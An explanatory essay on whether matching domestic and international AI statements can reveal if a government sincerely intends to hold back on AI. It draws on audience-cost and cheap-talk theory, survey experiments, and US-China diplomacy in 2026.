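# Domestic and International AI Messaging as a Test of Sincere Restraint

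## What the test compares

Governments talk about artificial intelligence (AI) to their own officials, legislators and voters, and to other governments at summits and in international bodies. They tend to describe AI at home as a race the country must win and abroad as a danger all countries share. Comparing what they say to each audience might help an outside observer judge whether a government's promise to hold back on AI is sincere. A promise made to foreigners seems more believable if the government's own officials hear the same thing, though it is hard to say how much more.

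The United States gave an example in the autumn of 2026. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that in September President Donald Trump was warning that any effort to regulate AI would help China, and that he had repeatedly declared that the nation that leads on the technology "wins". In November he met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A Chinese official who had read both statements would have to decide which position to plan for.

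### The terms

Restraint means holding back from AI development or use that a government could pursue, and accepting some competitive disadvantage as a result. The journalist Thompson (2026) notes in *How China Thinks About AI* that China is well behind the United States in computing power and data-centre construction. A slow pace caused by a shortage of chips does not count as restraint, and neither does a promise to give up something that nobody wanted.

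Restraint in using AI is also separate from restraint in developing it. A government can sincerely intend to keep humans in charge of weapons without intending to train its models more slowly. The Shenzhen agreement, as Bessent described it, concerned who takes part in a military decision. It put no limit on how fast either country builds more capable systems. Two months earlier, the two governments had agreed in Washington to hold a regular AI dialogue and open a channel for reporting incidents. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy group, pointed out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) that neither side agreed to slow anything down then either.

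A home message is what a government says about AI to its own officials, party members, legislators or public. A foreign message is what it says to other governments or to international bodies. The distinction depends on the intended audience, since foreigners can read most domestic speeches and citizens can read most diplomatic ones. The messages match when they express the same commitment to restraint, and there is a gap when they differ on whether, or how far, the government favours it.

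In the study of bargaining between states, cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make and later go back on without penalty. In a 2013 study of how states judge their adversaries, the political scientist Yarhi-Milo set out the usual reason for ignoring it. A government could make the same statement whether its intentions were good or bad, so the statement doesn't help others tell which they are.

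A costly signal is a statement or act that a government without the stated intention would lose too much by copying. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, defines costly signals by what senders lose if they back down or fail to make good on a promise or threat. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, specifies that the signal must be costly for a dishonest sender but need not be for an honest one. CSET's list of possible AI signals includes accounting tools for the chips in data centres. For example, a government could promise to stay below some limit on computing power and open its chip records to inspection. A government that means to keep the promise pays for some paperwork and loses some secrecy, but if it is planning a hidden training run, inspectors may discover the plan from the records.

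Restraint is one of the harder things to signal this way. Yoder compares coercive bargaining with reassurance. In coercive bargaining, a state wants to look determined, and it can often find a signal that requires little sacrifice if it really is determined. In reassurance, a state wants to look harmless, and the most prominent signals of that require sacrifice even from states that really are harmless, because holding back leaves them exposed if the other side does not. A well-meaning government may therefore decline to send such a signal and look much like an ill-meaning one from outside. Comparing messages is attractive partly because many texts exist even where acts of sacrifice are missing.

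### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis divided the evidence that states give about themselves into signals and indices. A signal is a statement or act whose meaning rests on a shared understanding, such as a diplomatic note or a pledge in a speech. Liars can send signals as easily as honest speakers can. An index is evidence that the observer believes is tied to what the actor really is or will do. In the 2000 profile *Robert Jervis*, Snyder describes indices as too costly, or too integral to the actor's basic make-up, to fake. Snyder adds that scholars now commonly use the terms "cheap talk" and "costly signals" instead.

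The newer term "costly signal" can mislead readers of Jervis's older book, because it means something a speaker cannot easily fake, whereas Jervis uses "signal" for something a speaker can fake. An index need not involve great expense, since some facts about a country are just hard to hide.

Which facts count as indices depends partly on the observer. In Yarhi-Milo's example, social unrest is an index of aggressive plans only to analysts who believe that troubled governments start foreign quarrels to distract their citizens. She examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on how the Carter and Reagan administrations assessed the Soviet Union and how Britain assessed Nazi Germany. Political leaders often disregarded costly signals and relied on vivid impressions, above all from personal meetings, while intelligence agencies gave more weight to military inventories.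 She did not try to establish who judged correctly, so her study doesn't show which evidence to prefer. It does suggest that leaders who come home from a summit convinced of the other side's sincerity may be relying on personal impressions.

The home message and the foreign message are each signals, because somebody wrote each of them for an audience and could have written something else. The comparison between them is meant to work as an index. A government needs its officials to understand what it wants from them, so it uses the home message to instruct them as well as to impress foreigners. A government that plans to race will find it awkward to instruct its own people to hold back.

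Once a government knows that foreigners study its domestic speeches, it can write those speeches for foreigners too, and a match between its domestic and international messages becomes an ordinary signal again. Jervis recognized this problem, and his 1970 book discusses the manipulation of indices. How hard a match is to fake depends on how much a false domestic message would hurt the government, including any political penalty leaders face when an audience sees them break their word.

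### Four patterns

A government can urge restraint on its domestic audience, its international audience, both, or neither. For each of these four combinations, the table gives one way a government that means to hold back could end up there and one way a government that means to race could.

| Urges restraint at home | Urges restraint abroad | Name | If it means to hold back | If it means to race |
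|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Match | It tells everyone its plan | It writes its home texts for foreign readers |
| No | Yes | Gap | It will slow down only if rivals do, and raises the matter only with them | It wants rivals to slow down alone |
| Yes | No | Gap | It hides its willingness in order to bargain | It is calming a worried public |
| No | No | Consistent, but no match | It fears that restraint would look weak | It tells everyone its plan |

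Every row has an entry in both of the last two columns, so no pattern is conclusive by itself. An observer needs to know how much more often one kind of government would produce a given pattern than the other.

The bottom row shows that consistency alone is not evidence of restraint. A government that rejects restraint before every audience is also consistent, and probably sincere. Trump came close to this in September 2026. Before the Washington summit he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and afterward he said that he still intended to outpace China, as SCSP recounts. An observer who treated consistency as a sign of restraint would wrongly count this case as restraint. The test therefore has to require a match, meaning that a government gives every audience the same message and that the message supports restraint.

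The two kinds of gap have different motives, which Yoder's distinction helps explain. A state that fears countermeasures has a reason to play down its ambitions abroad, whatever they are. China already faces countermeasures of a sort, since US-led restrictions keep it from buying the most advanced AI chips, so Beijing would have some reason to sound cooperative abroad even if it meant to race. A state that is bargaining for concessions has a reason to sound less willing to compromise than it is. A government that urges restraint only at home could therefore be one that has decided to be careful and wants concessions in return.

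Actual governments do not always fit in one row. In the same week as the Shenzhen agreement, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). American foreign messages thus included a commitment about military use and a refusal of international rules only days apart. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described the two governments as discussing safeguards in private even while Trump rejected them in public. Private talks are foreign messages too, so an observer who has only the public record may put a government in the wrong row.

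### Belief, intention and action

Asking whether a government is sincere can mean at least three things: whether the speaker believes the statement, whether the speaker intends to act on it, and whether the state then acts. Some definitions combine these. Casler and Jost (2025), who study why communication between states fails, adopt an earlier definition of perceived sincerity as a judgement about how likely a state is to behave as its leaders say it will. It is sensible for a rival to care about this, but a leader can fail the standard without lying.

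In the AI debate, it is common to believe that AI is dangerous without intending to slow down. Thompson says that when he talks to people about AI safety, he often hears that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but that it can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. Someone who accepts this argument fully believes in the danger and races anyway. Such a person could honestly warn a summit about the risks of AI, but listeners couldn't use the warning to predict restraint.

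A government can also intend to restrain AI without believing the reason it gives. It might limit AI because it worries about political control or jobs, but cite the danger of runaway AI because that sounds better abroad. A rival would have little reason to mind, because the restraint would be real, although it would last only as long as the actual motive.

Whether a leader can act on an intention depends on the rest of the state and, in AI, on a good part of the economy. CSET notes that private companies lead much of the innovation and that their motives may differ from those of their governments. A president can sincerely intend a slower pace and lack the means to impose it. Even an accurate reading of a rising state's intention today may not hold in ten years. Yoder argues that such a state may cooperate while others constrain it and stop once it has grown strong enough.

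Officials can also change the meaning of a leader's message as they draft and broadcast it, which Casler and Jost call transmission noise. Using archives from six countries, they compared two crises, one before and one after institutional reforms in India. In 1962, when the rules impeded the flow of information between leaders and officials, India sent China noisy messages, and the misreading that followed helped to bring on a war. In 1965, after the reforms, India's messages to Pakistan came through much more clearly. Two crises in one country can't establish how often this happens, but they do show that a state can contradict itself without intending to deceive. Some gaps between home and foreign messages on AI may arise only because two ministries didn't talk to each other.

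The question of how the messages compare bears more directly on intention than the other two questions do. A rival does not need to know what the speaker privately believes. The speaker's actions would settle the matter, but evidence of them may stay hidden or come too late to be useful.

### Why Washington and Beijing want to know

Washington's argument, as Thompson describes it, depends on the claim that China won't slow down. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Thompson that Bessent thinks losing to China on AI would leave the United States permanently subservient. Sheehan doubts this, but he does think the two countries are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, learning the other side's intentions would be pointless, because a player races even against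 an opponent who is sure to hold back. Knowing those intentions is useful to a government with what game theorists call stag hunt preferences, which would rather hold back together than race alone. Such a government would say, "We can't slow down unless China does."

Beijing has the same problem with American messages, and also suspects the motive behind them. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes Chinese experts who think that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate aim to contain China. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports a similar warning about safety talks from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. If the suspicion is right, China would lose ground by slowing down in response to American appeals, because its competitor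 never meant to stop; otherwise, it may be turning away a partner that would have slowed down with it.

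## Why the same message at home and abroad can carry a cost

If a government that meant to race on AI lost something by urging restraint on its own people, Beijing and Washington would have less reason to suspect each other. In the 1990s, the political scientist James Fearon developed a theory of how leaders lose by breaking their word at home. He wanted to explain military crises, so most of the evidence for and against the theory concerns threats to fight. A promise to hold back on AI is a different kind of commitment, so the theory needs some checking before anyone uses it to interpret AI speeches.

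### How a threat ties a leader's hands

In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) modelled a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, the political penalty for retreating from a position the leader took in public. This penalty grows as the public confrontation continues.

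Suppose a leader would lose 5 points of political support, on balance, by fighting over an island and none by quietly giving it up. A threat of war from this leader would be a bluff. Now suppose voters would take away 8 points for retreating after a public threat. After making one, the leader would lose less by fighting than by retreating, and so will fight. Another leader, who would lose 20 points by fighting, would still retreat, and would end up 8 points worse off than without the threat. That leader has a good reason to keep quiet, so a rival who hears a public threat can infer that the speaker is probably not someone who would lose 20 points by fighting.

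Snyder and Borghard (2011) explain in *The Cost of Empty Threats* that, in this theory, a public threat can reveal determination a leader already had, or commit a leader who had too little to carrying it out. If both leaders commit themselves before either learns how determined the other is, they can end up in a war that neither would have chosen at the start.

In Fearon's model, once a crisis begins, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, and the visible balance of military power and interests has no direct effect on which side does. Fearon expected democracies to have stronger audiences, and therefore to signal their intentions more credibly than autocracies. If this holds for AI, an observer should learn more from what an American president tells voters than from what a Chinese leader tells the party.

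Three years later, Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways to send a costly signal. Leaders tie their hands by creating audience costs, which they suffer only if they don't follow through. They sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops, and that money is gone whatever happens next. Fearon thought leaders should generally prefer to tie their hands, even though this makes war more likely.

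In AI, a president could tie hands by promising voters that no American company will train a model above some size. A government could sink costs by closing a data centre. Many acts would do some of both. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilization costs money whatever happens and also improves the chance of winning a war. In Slantchev's model, unlike models in which a signal only ties hands or only sinks costs, bluffing can make sense for a leader. A national agency for testing AI would also have both effects. It would cost money at once, and its staff would have reason to complain if the government later ignored them. But it might also make the country's own models more reliable, in which case a government that meant to race would want one too.

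### From threats to promises

Audience costs rarely appear in the historical record because leaders who expect a heavy penalty avoid making empty threats. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, therefore studied them through experiments in opinion surveys. Respondents read about a country that invaded its neighbour. Some then read that the US president had threatened to intervene and did not, while others read that the president had said the United States would stay out. Tomz also varied details such as the attacker's motive and military power. Approval of the president was 16 percentage points lower after the empty threat, and the penalty rose with the level of escalation. When asked why they disapproved, 72% of respondents cited the fact that the president had said one thing and done another.

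The president in Tomz's story breaks a promise to act, whereas a government that abandons AI restraint breaks a promise not to act. If people dislike inconsistency itself, they should punish both. Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested this in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015) with 2,226 respondents recruited in summer 2014 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Respondents read a version of Tomz's story in which the president either threatened to send forces or said that the United States would stay out, and then either sent forces or did not. When the president's words and actions differed, some respondents also read that the president had received new information and that military experts agreed with the change of course.

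| What the president said | What the president did | Approval | Approval when the president cited new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US will stay out | Stayed out | 51% | Not tested |
| The US will intervene | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| The US will intervene | Intervened | 53% | Not tested |
| The US will stay out | Intervened | 41% | 51% |

The fair comparison is between presidents who did the same thing in the end. On that comparison, an empty threat lowered approval by 22 points, and a broken promise to stay out lowered it by 12. The margin of error for the broken promise runs from 4 to 19 points, so the penalty is probably real but could be quite small.

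Citing new information removed the penalty in both cases. A president who cited it when dropping a threat was 14 points more popular than one who had never made a threat. A president who cited it when breaking a promise to stay out did about as well as one who had threatened to intervene and then did so. This weakens promises of AI restraint, because a government that wants to break one will nearly always have new information to cite, such as a rival's latest model or an intelligence report that nobody outside the government can check.

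Respondents did see some harm in the broken promise. The share who thought other countries would be unlikely to believe future American commitments rose by more than 30 points, about as much as it did for the empty threat. But the share who thought the president incompetent rose by only 8 points, compared with more than 30 for the empty threat.

Levy and colleagues suggest two reasons for the milder punishment. Respondents were more likely to assume that a president who went to war after promising not to had learned something new, even when the story did not say so. They may also have taken "stay out" to mean "stay out for now", whereas the threat named the event that would trigger it. The wording of an AI pledge could matter for the same reason. A promise to train nothing above a stated amount of computing power before 2028 leaves less room for reinterpretation than a promise to develop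 AI responsibly.

Even the 12-point penalty may not be reliable. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports that a repeat of the experiment in July and August 2021 again found a penalty for empty threats but none for breaking a promise to stay out. The direct evidence that people punish a broken promise of restraint is therefore limited to two experiments about war, one that found a modest penalty and one that found none.

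These experiments also leave out differences in how easily the public can detect a broken promise. Everyone can see that a threatened invasion did not happen, or that troops went in after a leader promised they wouldn't, but the public may never see a secret training run. Voters can't punish a breach they don't know about, so a promise of restraint constrains a leader only to the extent that inspectors, journalists or company employees are likely to expose a violation.

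### Do people mind the inconsistency or the policy?

In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) argued that the usual experiments mix two kinds of punishment. People may punish a leader for being inconsistent, and also for threatening force in the first place, which the paper calls a belligerence cost. Kertzer and Brutger's experiment separated the two, and they concluded that earlier ones may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency.

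This could explain why Levy and colleagues found unequal penalties. Let *i* be the approval a president loses for inconsistency and *b* the approval lost for having made a threat, and assume that *b* is the same whatever the president does afterwards. A president who makes an empty threat loses both, compared with one who promised to stay out and did. A president who breaks a promise to stay out loses only *i*, and the consistent president in that comparison has already lost *b* for making a threat. So:

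- *i* + *b* = 22
- *i* − *b* = 12

Solving these gives *i* = 17 and *b* = 5. The numbers are only illustrative, since the reasons that Levy and colleagues give could produce the same difference. On the same assumption, if *i* − *b* was zero in the 2021 result while *i* + *b* was not, then people punished both inconsistency and threats, by the same amount. They would still have cared whether presidents keep their word, even though the result showed no penalty for broken promises.

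In AI, *b* corresponds to the public's view of restraint itself. A leader who promises restraint to people who dislike it loses support right away and may win some back by breaking the promise. If people like restraint, the leader gains support by promising it and loses support by breaking the promise, but some of that loss would have come from racing even without a promise. Kertzer and Brutger also found that the size of these losses depends a good deal on the leader's constituency, so national averages may mislead.

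Other researchers doubt that inconsistency matters much. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?*, a 2019 article, found that most of the measured penalty came from people believing the leader was incompetent for failing to get the outcome they wanted. A government that dropped its promise of restraint and then stayed ahead of its rival might therefore lose very little.

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including the Suez crisis, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. They found no case in which a public that preferred a softer policy punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. In the few cases where audience costs played some part, the public already wanted a hard line. People cared about the policy's outcome and the country's honour, which were at stake whether or not the leader had made a threat.

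They also argue that authoritarian governments threatened by democracies don't think about audience costs the way the theory requires. If the same is true of reassurance, a president's promise to American voters will do little to calm Beijing. Chinese officials would have to believe that voters would punish the president for breaking the promise, and that the president fears this punishment. The Chinese experts whom Qi quotes already suspect American motives, so they seem unlikely to reason this way.

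Leaders try to avoid clear commitments. Snyder and Borghard cite an older study by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no threat in twentieth-century crises that committed a leader to anything new. Leaders were usually vague about when, where and how they would respond. The Eisenhower administration, for example, promised to answer aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing". Leaders who want to retreat can also say that the rival's action was not the kind they had warned about, or that a concession on another issue has made a response unnecessary. A pledge to keep AI "under human control" leaves at least as much room to retreat, because governments can disagree about what counts as control.

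Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, goes further and argues that states avoid tying their hands whenever they can. They fear that a binding commitment will drag them into a war they want to avoid, so their alliance treaties always contain flexible language. They prefer to sink costs, which makes a commitment more believable without preventing states from backing out. Reiter limits this claim to commitments to go to war and expects leaders to weigh credibility against flexibility in other areas.

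A binding promise on AI is dangerous because the government might keep it while a rival races ahead. A leader who fears losing the AI race as much as Bessent reportedly does will find this almost as frightening as the wrong war. Even a government that sincerely wants both sides to slow down would want a way out in case the other side cheats, so an escape clause in a pledge of restraint is only weak evidence of bad faith. The condition that triggers the clause is more informative. Others can check a condition like "unless a rival exceeds the same limit", while "unless national security requires otherwise" lets the government leave whenever it likes.

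### Audiences in a one-party state

In Fearon's theory, an autocrat faces few audience costs because the public can't vote the autocrat out. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that elites can punish the leader instead, since many autocrats depend on party officials, generals or others who could remove them. This makes a threat credible only if the elites have a reason to punish the leader and can coordinate, and if foreign governments can see that punishment is possible. In a statistical analysis of military disputes, Weeks found that democracies were no better at generating audience costs than most autocracies. The weakest signals came from regimes in which one person controls appointments and the security services.

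By Weeks's argument, China's large party elite could punish a leader who misled it. But Xi has removed senior rivals and generals, and in 2018 the legislature abolished the limit on presidential terms. An outsider would struggle to say who could punish him for breaking a promise about AI, or how anyone abroad would know. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) estimates audience costs from a model of crisis escalation and connects them to a free press and the rules for removing leaders. China has no free press, and its citizens cannot vote on who leads them. A promise of restraint from Xi to the party should therefore carry a smaller audience cost than the same promise from a leader whom colleagues could easily replace.

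Ordinary citizens still have some influence. Jessica Chen Weiss has studied how Beijing handles nationalist protests against foreign countries. When the government allows them, compromise becomes more dangerous because the crowd may turn on leaders who look weak. Stopping them shows foreigners that the government wants to compromise, though it risks looking unpatriotic at home. Snyder and Borghard object that this stretches the idea of audience costs, since the crowd is angry about a weak policy and may not care whether anyone broke a promise.

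Still, the mechanism is useful here because it can work in favour of restraint. Most of the literature is about how governments show that they will fight, but when Beijing stops a protest, it takes a political risk at home to show that it would rather avoid a fight. An AI equivalent might be censoring nationalist commentators who attack a concession to Washington, although foreigners would find that harder to notice than the stopping of a protest.

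Survey experiments suggest that the Chinese public reacts in some of the same ways as the American public. Weiss and Allan Dafoe (2019) asked Chinese respondents about territorial and maritime disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force, but vague threats that came to nothing raised their approval. Approval also rose when the government justified restraint by promising future success. Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston (2018) tested reasons a Chinese leader could give for backing down in a crisis with Japan over disputed islands. Several reduced public disapproval, including an appeal to China's identity as a peaceful nation and a warning about the economic cost of conflict.

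These results suggest that a Chinese leader who wanted to slow down on AI could probably find an explanation the public would accept. The leader might also be able to justify dropping an earlier promise of restraint, but neither study tested this. Respondents in both studies judged a government that had failed to act, not one that had promised to hold back and then went ahead.

### Instructions to officials

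Audience costs require somebody to get angry, but an instruction to officials can impose burdens even if nobody does. Officials at home mostly hear about a leader's summit speech as news, while an authoritative text that binds or instructs them changes their work. Ministries draft rules to carry it out, local governments move money and staff, and companies prepare for inspections. Officials who want promotion turn down projects that seem to conflict with it.

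A government that planned to race and issued such a text only to impress foreigners would have to decide what to tell its own people. If it let them obey the text, it would slow down its programme. If it privately told them all to ignore the text, thousands of people would know about the deception and any of them could reveal it. If it told only a few trusted officials, everyone else would go on obeying, and those officials would keep running into colleagues who took the rules seriously.

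This cost begins as soon as the text is issued, so it resembles a sunk cost more than tied hands. Reversing the text adds to the cost, because by then offices, budgets and careers depend on the old policy. A speech abroad has few of these consequences unless someone at home turns it into instructions. This difference is the better reason to care whether a foreign promise also appears in domestic texts, and it doesn't depend on whether voters or party elites would punish a broken promise.

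The cost still varies from text to text. A directive that tells officials both to strengthen safety management and to speed up development doesn't require anyone to slow down. Chinese documents in particular vary widely in how binding they are. A government can also exempt its army and a few favoured companies from a policy of restraint and race through them, while the rest of the bureaucracy sincerely carries the policy out. An observer who compared only the public texts would then find that the domestic and international messages match, and wrongly conclude that the government as a whole was holding back.

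Reversing a commitment does less damage to a leader's reputation when a predecessor made it. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, which could not make him look inconsistent because he had never made the commitment. Xi has led China's ruling party since 2012, so a Chinese reversal on AI would more likely require him to contradict himself.

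### Costly signals in AI

CSET's report on signals in AI, *Decoding Intentions* by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner (2023), adds installment costs and reducible costs to Fearon's two mechanisms, tying hands and sunk costs. Its examples of tying hands include national policy statements, votes in international bodies and public commitments to test AI models. Its examples of sunk costs include licensing requirements and large investments in testing facilities. Installment costs are those the sender keeps paying over time, such as the continued use of accounting tools for AI chips. Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender can offset them later. One example is investment in models whose workings people can understand, which may eventually pay for itself.

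Sending the same message at home and abroad is mainly a case of tied hands, the mechanism with the least evidence for its effect on promises of restraint. Installment costs fit restraint better. A government that opens its chip records to inspectors every month has to keep choosing restraint, and its rival finds out within weeks if it stops. A reducible cost is a less convincing signal of restraint because, as with the testing agency, a government that expects to recover the money may be investing in order to compete. To be a stronger kind of signal, a domestic message would have to set up something that keeps requiring money or limiting the government's freedom of action, such as an inspectorate with its own budget and the power to stop a training run.

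Whether a promise at home also constrains a leader depends on public opinion, and in 2026 most Americans thought AI was moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found in February that 63% of adults held this view, while 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. A YouGov poll from late May (2026) found the same view among 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents. About a quarter of adults used chatbots every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), yet more adults expected AI to affect them badly than well.

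Voters who dislike the pace of AI may still not want their own country to hold back while a rival does not. In a Fox News poll that came closer to measuring this, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach that manages the risks, and two in ten preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Republicans, conservatives and voters over 65 were more willing than others to forge ahead, but majorities of these groups also preferred caution. The poll did not ask voters whether they would accept falling behind China, or whether they would vote against a president who promised caution and then dropped it. Voters also disagreed about who should regulate AI, and only 11% chose the president, which would make it easier for a president to blame a broken promise on Congress or the companies.

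Given this public opinion, an American president would probably gain support by promising restraint. A president who secretly meant to race would gain it too, so Beijing would learn little from the promise itself. A president who broke the promise would lose support only later, and only if voters noticed that development had not slowed and cared enough to change their votes. Some of those voters would be angry about the pace even if the president had promised nothing.

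These polls cover only Americans. Beijing controls much more of what its citizens hear about AI than Washington does, and the experiments by Weiss and Dafoe suggest that it could make restraint popular. In either country, a promise to hold back is more informative when the home audience does not want to hear it. A president who asked defence officials and chip makers to accept a slower pace would risk more than one who told worried parents the same thing.

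## A worked model of one speaker and two audiences

A home audience that dislikes restraint can make a leader's promise believable even if nobody punishes broken promises. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, worked out when this happens. In their model, the leader's words have no direct consequences for the leader, bind nobody and put no reputation at risk. The leader cares only about what each audience does in response.

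### The model

Suppose a leader knows whether their government is a restrainer, which will hold back on AI, or a racer, which won't. A foreign rival and a home audience know how common each type is, but not which one they face. The rival would slow its own programme if it knew it faced a restrainer and speed it up if it knew it faced a racer. The home audience, say AI companies and the officials who work with them, would back a leader who meant to race and withdraw support from one who didn't.

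Farrell and Gibbons give the leader a payoff from each audience and add the two together. The payoff is zero if the audience mistakes the leader's type. If the audience recognises it, the payoff is *r* from the rival or *h* from the home audience, and either can be negative. For example, a racer's *r* is negative because a racer would prefer the rival to mistake it for a restrainer.

A message is credible if neither type would want to lie to listeners who believed it. This gives three conditions:

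- A private message to the rival is credible if *r* is at least zero for both types.
- A private message to the home audience is credible if *h* is at least zero for both types.
- A public message, which both audiences hear, is credible if *r* + *h* is at least zero for both types.

If one type would lie, listeners who understand the situation ignore the message, even when the other type sends it honestly.

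A government talking only to its rival will rarely meet the condition, since both types want the rival to slow down. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves that costless messages carry no information when every type of sender wants the same cooperation from the listener. It also finds that a very small cost can make them partly informative if the cost differs between types. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, is more optimistic about ordinary diplomacy. In Trager's model, a state that feels threatened can arm or change its alliances, and an adversary's statements alone can affect how that state judges the adversary's intentions. This probably gives threats more credibility than promises of restraint, because only a threat may provoke those responses.

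### An illustrative example

The numbers below are made up to show how the conditions work.

| Type | Value of being recognised by the rival (*r*) | Value of being recognised at home (*h*) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrainer | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| Racer | −4 | +6 | +2 |

Neither private message is credible, because the racer would lie to the rival to avoid losing 4, and the restrainer would lie at home to avoid losing 2. But a public message is credible, because both sums are positive.

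It helps to write out what each type would get from every pair of messages, if each audience believed what it heard.

| Told to the rival | Told at home | Restrainer gets | Racer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Restraint | 1 | 0 |
| Race | Race | 0 | 2 |
| Restraint | Race | 3 | 6 |
| Race | Restraint | −2 | −4 |

If the audiences can't hear each other, both types of leader do best by saying "restraint" abroad and "race" at home, so an observer who compares the messages can't tell which type is speaking. If the audiences can hear each other, the leader has to tell them the same thing. The restrainer then does better by saying "restraint" and the racer by saying "race", so an observer who finds "restraint" in both messages can tell that the leader is a restrainer. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, because each audience keeps the leader honest with the other.

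Fairly small changes in the home payoffs undo this result. If the racer's reward at home falls from 6 to 3, its sum is −1, and it claims restraint everywhere, as the restrainer does. Every government's messages then match. If instead the racer's reward stays at 6 and the restrainer's penalty at home rises from 2 to 5, the restrainer's sum is −2, and it publicly claims to race. The rival then hears the same claim from both types and never learns that the restrainer would have slowed down.

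Comparing messages therefore works only if each audience hears what the other is told and the home stakes are the right size. With the foreign payoffs in the example, the racer must gain at least 4 from being recognised at home, and the restrainer can lose at most 3. These conditions can't both hold if home support is worth the same to each type, because a reward of 4 for the racer would mean a penalty of 4 for the restrainer. The example works because the racer values home support more. That is plausible, since a racer needs companies to build data centres quickly, but a leader who asks a country to hold back may need just as much support.

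An observer also has to know roughly what the payoffs are. A match is conclusive if the racer's home reward is 6 and uninformative if it is 3, and a foreign analyst would find it hard to tell which value is right.

### Other home audiences

The home audience in the example wants a race, but most American voters in the 2026 polls preferred caution. If being recognized as such by voters is worth +2 to a restrainer and −2 to a racer, the sums become +5 for the restrainer and −6 for the racer, so the racer promises restraint to both voters and rivals. Beijing then cannot tell from matching messages whether the speaker is a restrainer or a racer.

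Officials who carry out the policy are a different kind of audience, because either type of government needs them to understand its real plan. So *h* is positive for both types, and the government can be honest with officials in private. If their understanding is worth +5 to either type and the government instructs them in a document that the rival can also read, the sums are +8 and +1. Both are positive, so the document is truthful, and the rival learns something that the government could not have credibly told it in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline.

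If the officials' understanding is worth only +2, the racer's sum falls to −2. The racer would now rather mislead its own officials than let the rival read the truth, and the document stops being credible. This is subversion, in which one audience's presence spoils honest communication with the other. A government that can also send its officials secret orders has less need for the open document to be accurate, which makes subversion more likely. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that the same could happen at summits if leaders had to negotiate entirely in public, because they might only posture for their voters.

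The model has five cases in all.

| Case | Credible in private | Credible in public |
|---|---|---|
| Full communication | With both audiences | Yes |
| One-sided discipline | With one audience | Yes |
| Mutual discipline | With neither | Yes |
| Subversion | With one audience | No |
| No communication | With neither | No |

A leader who would be honest with each audience separately would also be honest with both together, because the sum of two numbers that are at least zero can't be negative. The table therefore has no case in which a leader would be honest with each audience in private but not with both in public. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean 2008) found that such a case can arise with three types of speaker. AI policy plausibly has a third type, a government that will hold back only if its rival does.

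A leader who could speak honestly in public may still do better by saying nothing. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion, who may prefer not to reveal the choice if both will stay in the hope of getting it. In the AI example, suppose that if the leader says nothing, the rival would slow down and the home audience would back a race. Silence is then worth 3 to the restrainer and 6 to the racer, against 1 and 2 for telling the truth. But if the rival assumes the worst and races, silence is worth nothing to the restrainer, who does better by speaking. So mutual suspicion between Washington and Beijing could give a restrainer more reason to declare itself openly.

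### Do people behave this way?

*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) tested the model on 48 Princeton students, who played for money. The sender saw whether the state was heads or tails and sent a free message to one or two receivers, who then chose an action. In the game designed for mutual discipline, senders told the truth 94% of the time when they addressed both receivers in public, compared with 43% for one kind of receiver and 63% for the other when they addressed each alone. Messages unrelated to the state would be true about half the time.

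The receivers did less well. In the game of one-sided discipline, senders were truthful 92% of the time, but the receiver whose interests conflicted with theirs acted on the message only 17% of the time. Battaglini and Makarov think these receivers noticed their own conflict with the sender and ignored the other audience. Receivers made fewer such mistakes with practice. Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues also found in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (2013) that speaking publicly disciplined senders, but much less than the theory predicts.

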